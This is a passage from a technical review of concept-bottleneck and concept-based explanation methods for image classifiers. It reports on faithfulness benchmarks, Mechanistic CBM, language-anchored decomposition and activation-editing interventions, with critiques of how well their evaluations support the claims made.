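| Random directions and importances | 3% | 98% | 1% | 0.883 |

The ICE test misses the random importances because it does not use importances. The ConceptSHAP test trains a small network to turn concept scores back into activations, and it rates random concepts far above perfect ones. The network can probably recover the activations from random directions, just as a label predictor can. The second row also shows that agreement on the top class is a poor test, since the probabilities have a very large error despite 97.5% agreement.

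Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. On the object photographs, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.195. The other six had errors from 0.384 to 0.932, although three of them matched the network's top class at least 98.9% of the time. In age estimation, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts describe other images poorly.

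The surrogate may be too strict for some methods. CRAFT, for example, gets its importances from a sensitivity analysis, so part of its error of 0.878 may come from treating those numbers as multipliers.

The benchmark covers explanations made of unnamed concepts, not post-hoc CBMs. Kumar and Ahuja treat CBMs separately, as models meant to replace the original network. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues also find that explanations added after training are not always faithful to the model, and they build the concepts into the network instead.

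A similar comparison would be easy to run for a post-hoc CBM, because the CBM and the original classifier both give class scores for every image. A large error would show that the CBM does not describe the original classifier accurately. A small error would be weaker evidence that it does, because a label predictor trained on enough random scores can reproduce the original classifier exactly. The random explanations in the table fail partly because nobody fitted their importances to the network.

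### Mechanistic CBM

Another approach is to start with concepts taken from the backbone. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM).

1. **Extraction.** A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the backbone's activations a from a hidden layer u in which few units are active at once. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |uⱼ|, where â is the rebuilt version and the second term pushes most units towards zero. Ideally, each remaining unit responds to one concept. The researchers drop units that are almost never active and barely affect the network's performance.
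2. **Naming.** GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, receives ten images that strongly activate a unit, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It proposes a short name, which can't be the name of a class. Units with nearly identical names merge.
3. **Annotation.** GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, 25 at a time. About half of these images activate the unit. The 25 images that activate it most serve as a reference.
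4. **Training.** A new concept predictor learns from these labels, and a sparse linear label predictor then learns the classes from its scores.

De Santis and colleagues train new concept scores to fit the units' names. They do not use the units themselves as scores because a name is "only a hypothesis" about what a unit does.

They compare models at the same number of contributing concepts (NCC). NCC is the smallest number of concepts that make up 95% of the total absolute contribution to a class score, averaged over images and classes, whereas NEC counts non-zero weights. In the first toy example, the contributions to species B were 1.5, 0.9 and −0.2, whose absolute values sum to 2.6. The largest two make up only 92% of that total, so the count for B is three. The table gives class accuracy at an NCC of 5.

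| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked in every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

De Santis and colleagues changed VLG-CBM because its class-specific labelling leaks the class. If a concept can be labelled positive for only one species, its label almost identifies that species. When they replaced all the CUB concepts in the unmodified VLG-CBM with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still nearly matched the original network with only one or two concepts per prediction. This result weakens the earlier evidence that VLG-CBM's accuracy with five concepts per class comes from meaningful concepts.

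Random phrases did much worse when every concept was checked in every image. M-CBM's real concepts beat random phrases when three to five concepts contributed to a prediction, but the two did about equally well with ten or more. So M-CBM's accuracy is some evidence for its concepts only when its explanations use few of them.

De Santis and colleagues measured the sparse autoencoder's agreement with the original network by replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The network kept 98.4% of its accuracy on CUB and 96.6% on ImageNet, so the autoencoder's unnamed units hold nearly everything the original classifier needs. They compared the finished CBM with the original network only on overall accuracy. Two models that are right on 76.7% and 73.7% of the birds could disagree on as few as 3% of them or as many as half.

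### How naming can bring unfaithfulness back

M-CBM's scores come from the backbone's activations, but they are trained to match targets from GPT-4.1. If a concept's name doesn't fit its unit, the new score may reflect the name rather than what the unit responded to. De Santis and colleagues found some dubious skin-tone concepts for moles, which they attribute to GPT-4.1 overinterpreting the highlighting of the surrounding skin.

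The annotations can be wrong too. On CUB's own concepts, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time when it saw 25 images at once and 74.0% when it saw them one by one, which would cost 25 times as much. The human labels are noisy, so these figures somewhat understate its accuracy. M-CBM's scores reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 on CUB, against 0.62 for the modified VLG-CBM. However, each model was tested on labels from its own annotator, so M-CBM's result shows that it can learn GPT-4.1's labels but doesn't show whether those labels are right.

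Another experiment tested whether misleading reference images affect the annotations. The researchers replaced five of the 25 reference images with ones showing a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked as positive 23.2% of test images showing that other concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They take this as reassurance that GPT-4.1 follows the concept's name. But only 293 test images showed the other concept, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If GPT-4.1 does follow the name over the images, the reference images offer little protection against a wrong name.

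Replacing the annotator shows its influence most clearly. When the open model InternVL3.5 did the naming and annotation, M-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 56.8%, and the number of concepts fell from 2,648 to 1,768. The backbone was the same, so the method produced two quite different sets of concepts meant to describe what one network had learned.

### Language-anchored decomposition

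Akash and colleagues keep the original classifier and calculate each score from its activations. Their method, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), works on one class at a time.

1. A language model proposes 25 visible features of the class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat.
2. CLIP measures how well each phrase fits each location in the training images, with a small red circle drawn around the location. The results form a matrix S, with a row for each location and a column for each phrase.
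3. The method collects the backbone's activations at the same locations in a matrix A and finds the non-negative matrix W that minimises ½‖A − SWᵀ‖². Each column of W is then a direction in the backbone's activations that belongs to one phrase.
4. For a new image, W stays fixed, and the method finds the non-negative scores that best rebuild the image's activations. CLIP plays no part in this step.

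Unlike in a label-free CBM, CLIP only helps choose the directions, and the scores on a new image depend on how well those directions account for the backbone's own activations.

On 500 ImageNet classes, the original final layer chose the same class from the rebuilt activations almost every time. Akash and colleagues also added concepts in order of importance to restore the prediction, and removed them in that order to destroy it. LAD scored 0.973 for addition and 0.902 for removal, where higher is better. FACE, a method with unnamed concepts, scored 0.952 and 0.939. When LAD learned S freely instead of taking it from CLIP, agreement on the class stayed the same, but the removal score fell to 0.507. The CLIP maps therefore change which directions LAD finds.

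Kumar and Ahuja describe weaknesses in these tests. Agreement on the top class can hide large errors, and it should be easy to achieve with directions fitted to images of a single class. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and can produce activations unlike any the network has processed before, so the network may respond unpredictably.

The concept names have less support than the concept directions. Akash and colleagues show that the scores change considerably when the activations must be reconstructed from them, which they take as evidence that the backbone determines which concepts remain. But the scores also move away from the CLIP similarities that justified the names. The evidence that "pointy ears" still means pointy ears is a set of example heat maps, not a comparison with labelled images. A control with random phrases, like the one for M-CBM, would help show whether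 the words matter.

The method also works much better on some images than others. The removal score was 0.954 on photographs of the retina but 0.418 on skin lesions. In the skin images, the concepts mostly marked the edge of the lesion and the skin around it instead of the interior that dermatologists examine. The score was only 0.02 on a vision transformer, where the concept "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. That score is hard to interpret because the transformer classifies from a separate summary that the removal left intact.

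### Changing the activations

Correcting a score in a post-hoc CBM leaves the original classifier as it was. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply the correction to an ordinary network instead. They train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z at some layer, using a small set of images with concept labels. When a user supplies correct values c′, the method looks for new activations z′ that minimise

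λ × (probe's error on c′) + distance between z and z′.

The rest of the network then computes the class from z′.

A linear case shows how this tests whether the network uses a concept. If the probe is q(z) = v·z + b and has to report c′ exactly, the smallest possible change is

z′ = z + (c′ − q(z)) v/‖v‖².

If the remaining layer is linear with weights w, the class score changes by (c′ − q(z)) (w·v)/‖v‖². In the example with two activations, the beak's direction is v = (0, 1) and the classifier's weights are w = (2, 0), so w·v is zero and correcting the beak has no effect. When an edit does change the class score, it is less safe to conclude that the classifier uses the beak. If curved beaks and red wings usually occur together, the probe's beak score may depend partly on wing colour, and the edit will then change both.

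Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average class loss before the edit minus the average loss after it. This is intervention harm with the sign reversed, extended to networks without a bottleneck. On the animal dataset AwA2, correct concept values improved an ordinary network's predictions, in one example changing the prediction from "otter" to "grizzly bear". As on CUB, though, the correct values also identify the species.

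The result was different for chest x-rays. The task was to predict whether a radiologist had recorded any finding, and the concepts were 13 labels such as fracture. A probe on the ordinary network ranked the images for these concepts about as well as a CBM trained on them, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.743 and 0.744. Yet editing the activations to match the correct labels didn't improve the network's predictions, even though a fracture is itself a finding. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these concepts. The probe may instead have been too inaccurate to find the right directions. They also point out that intervenability can be low when the activations already represent the concepts almost perfectly, but that is unlikely here.

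They then retrained the layers after the edited one to lower the class loss measured after corrections. Corrections now helped, and by more than they did in the CBM. Even without corrections, the area under the curve for predicting the class rose from 0.789 to 0.808. On synthetic data, about 50 labelled examples were enough for edits to have a clear effect.

The retraining makes the network depend more on the concepts, so successful retraining doesn't show that the original network depended on them. Average intervenability also doesn't show which individual concepts the network uses. The backbone up to the edited layer stays the same, and each correction still applies to one image.

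### Distilling a corrected bottleneck into the network

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents CBM-HNMU, a method that changes the network for all images. It edits the original classifier, unlike methods that correct labels with influence functions, and it needs no concept labels.

1. It finds the classes that the network most often confuses with each other.
2. CRAFT, one of the methods in the SURF benchmark, extracts image regions that matter to the network. CLIP compares these regions with phrases written by a language model, and the average similarities become the concept scores.
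3. A linear label predictor learns to reproduce the network's outputs for the confused classes.
4. The method adds up how much each concept lowers the score of the right class or raises that of a wrong one. It sets the weights of the worst concepts to zero.
5. The original network trains for ten rounds to match a combined target. For most classes, the target is the network's own earlier probability. If the confused classes had 70% between them, the corrected bottleneck decides how to divide that 70%.

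The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where one network's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 83.6%. For two networks, Xiong and colleagues also removed concepts at random.

| Network and dataset | Original | Random concepts removed | Selected concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
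| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

Selecting which concepts to remove helped every time, but removing concepts at random produced about two fifths of the total gain. Random removal doesn't identify harmful concepts, so that part of the gain must have another cause, possibly the extra training on validation images. A run with no concepts removed would help to show whether it does. The researchers also tried removing several different numbers of concepts and kept the best, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

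Before the edit, Xiong and colleagues compared the bottleneck's accuracy on the confused classes with the network's and found that the two generally matched. They also show selected examples in which the network relied less on the removed concepts after the edit. In one, the network had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea. When the method removed "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", the importance of the matching image region fell from 0.11 to 0.05. Neither plant has a spadix, the fleshy spike of an arum, so the phrase probably stood for the centre of the flower in general.

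The researchers drew these examples from errors that the edit had fixed, so the examples don't show how often the network's reliance on a removed concept fell. Thirty volunteers also judged the removed concepts to be confusing cues, but their judgments reflect how the concepts look to people and don't show what the network uses. The researchers could measure agreement after the edit by fitting a new bottleneck to the edited network and comparing the concepts' contributions across the whole test set.
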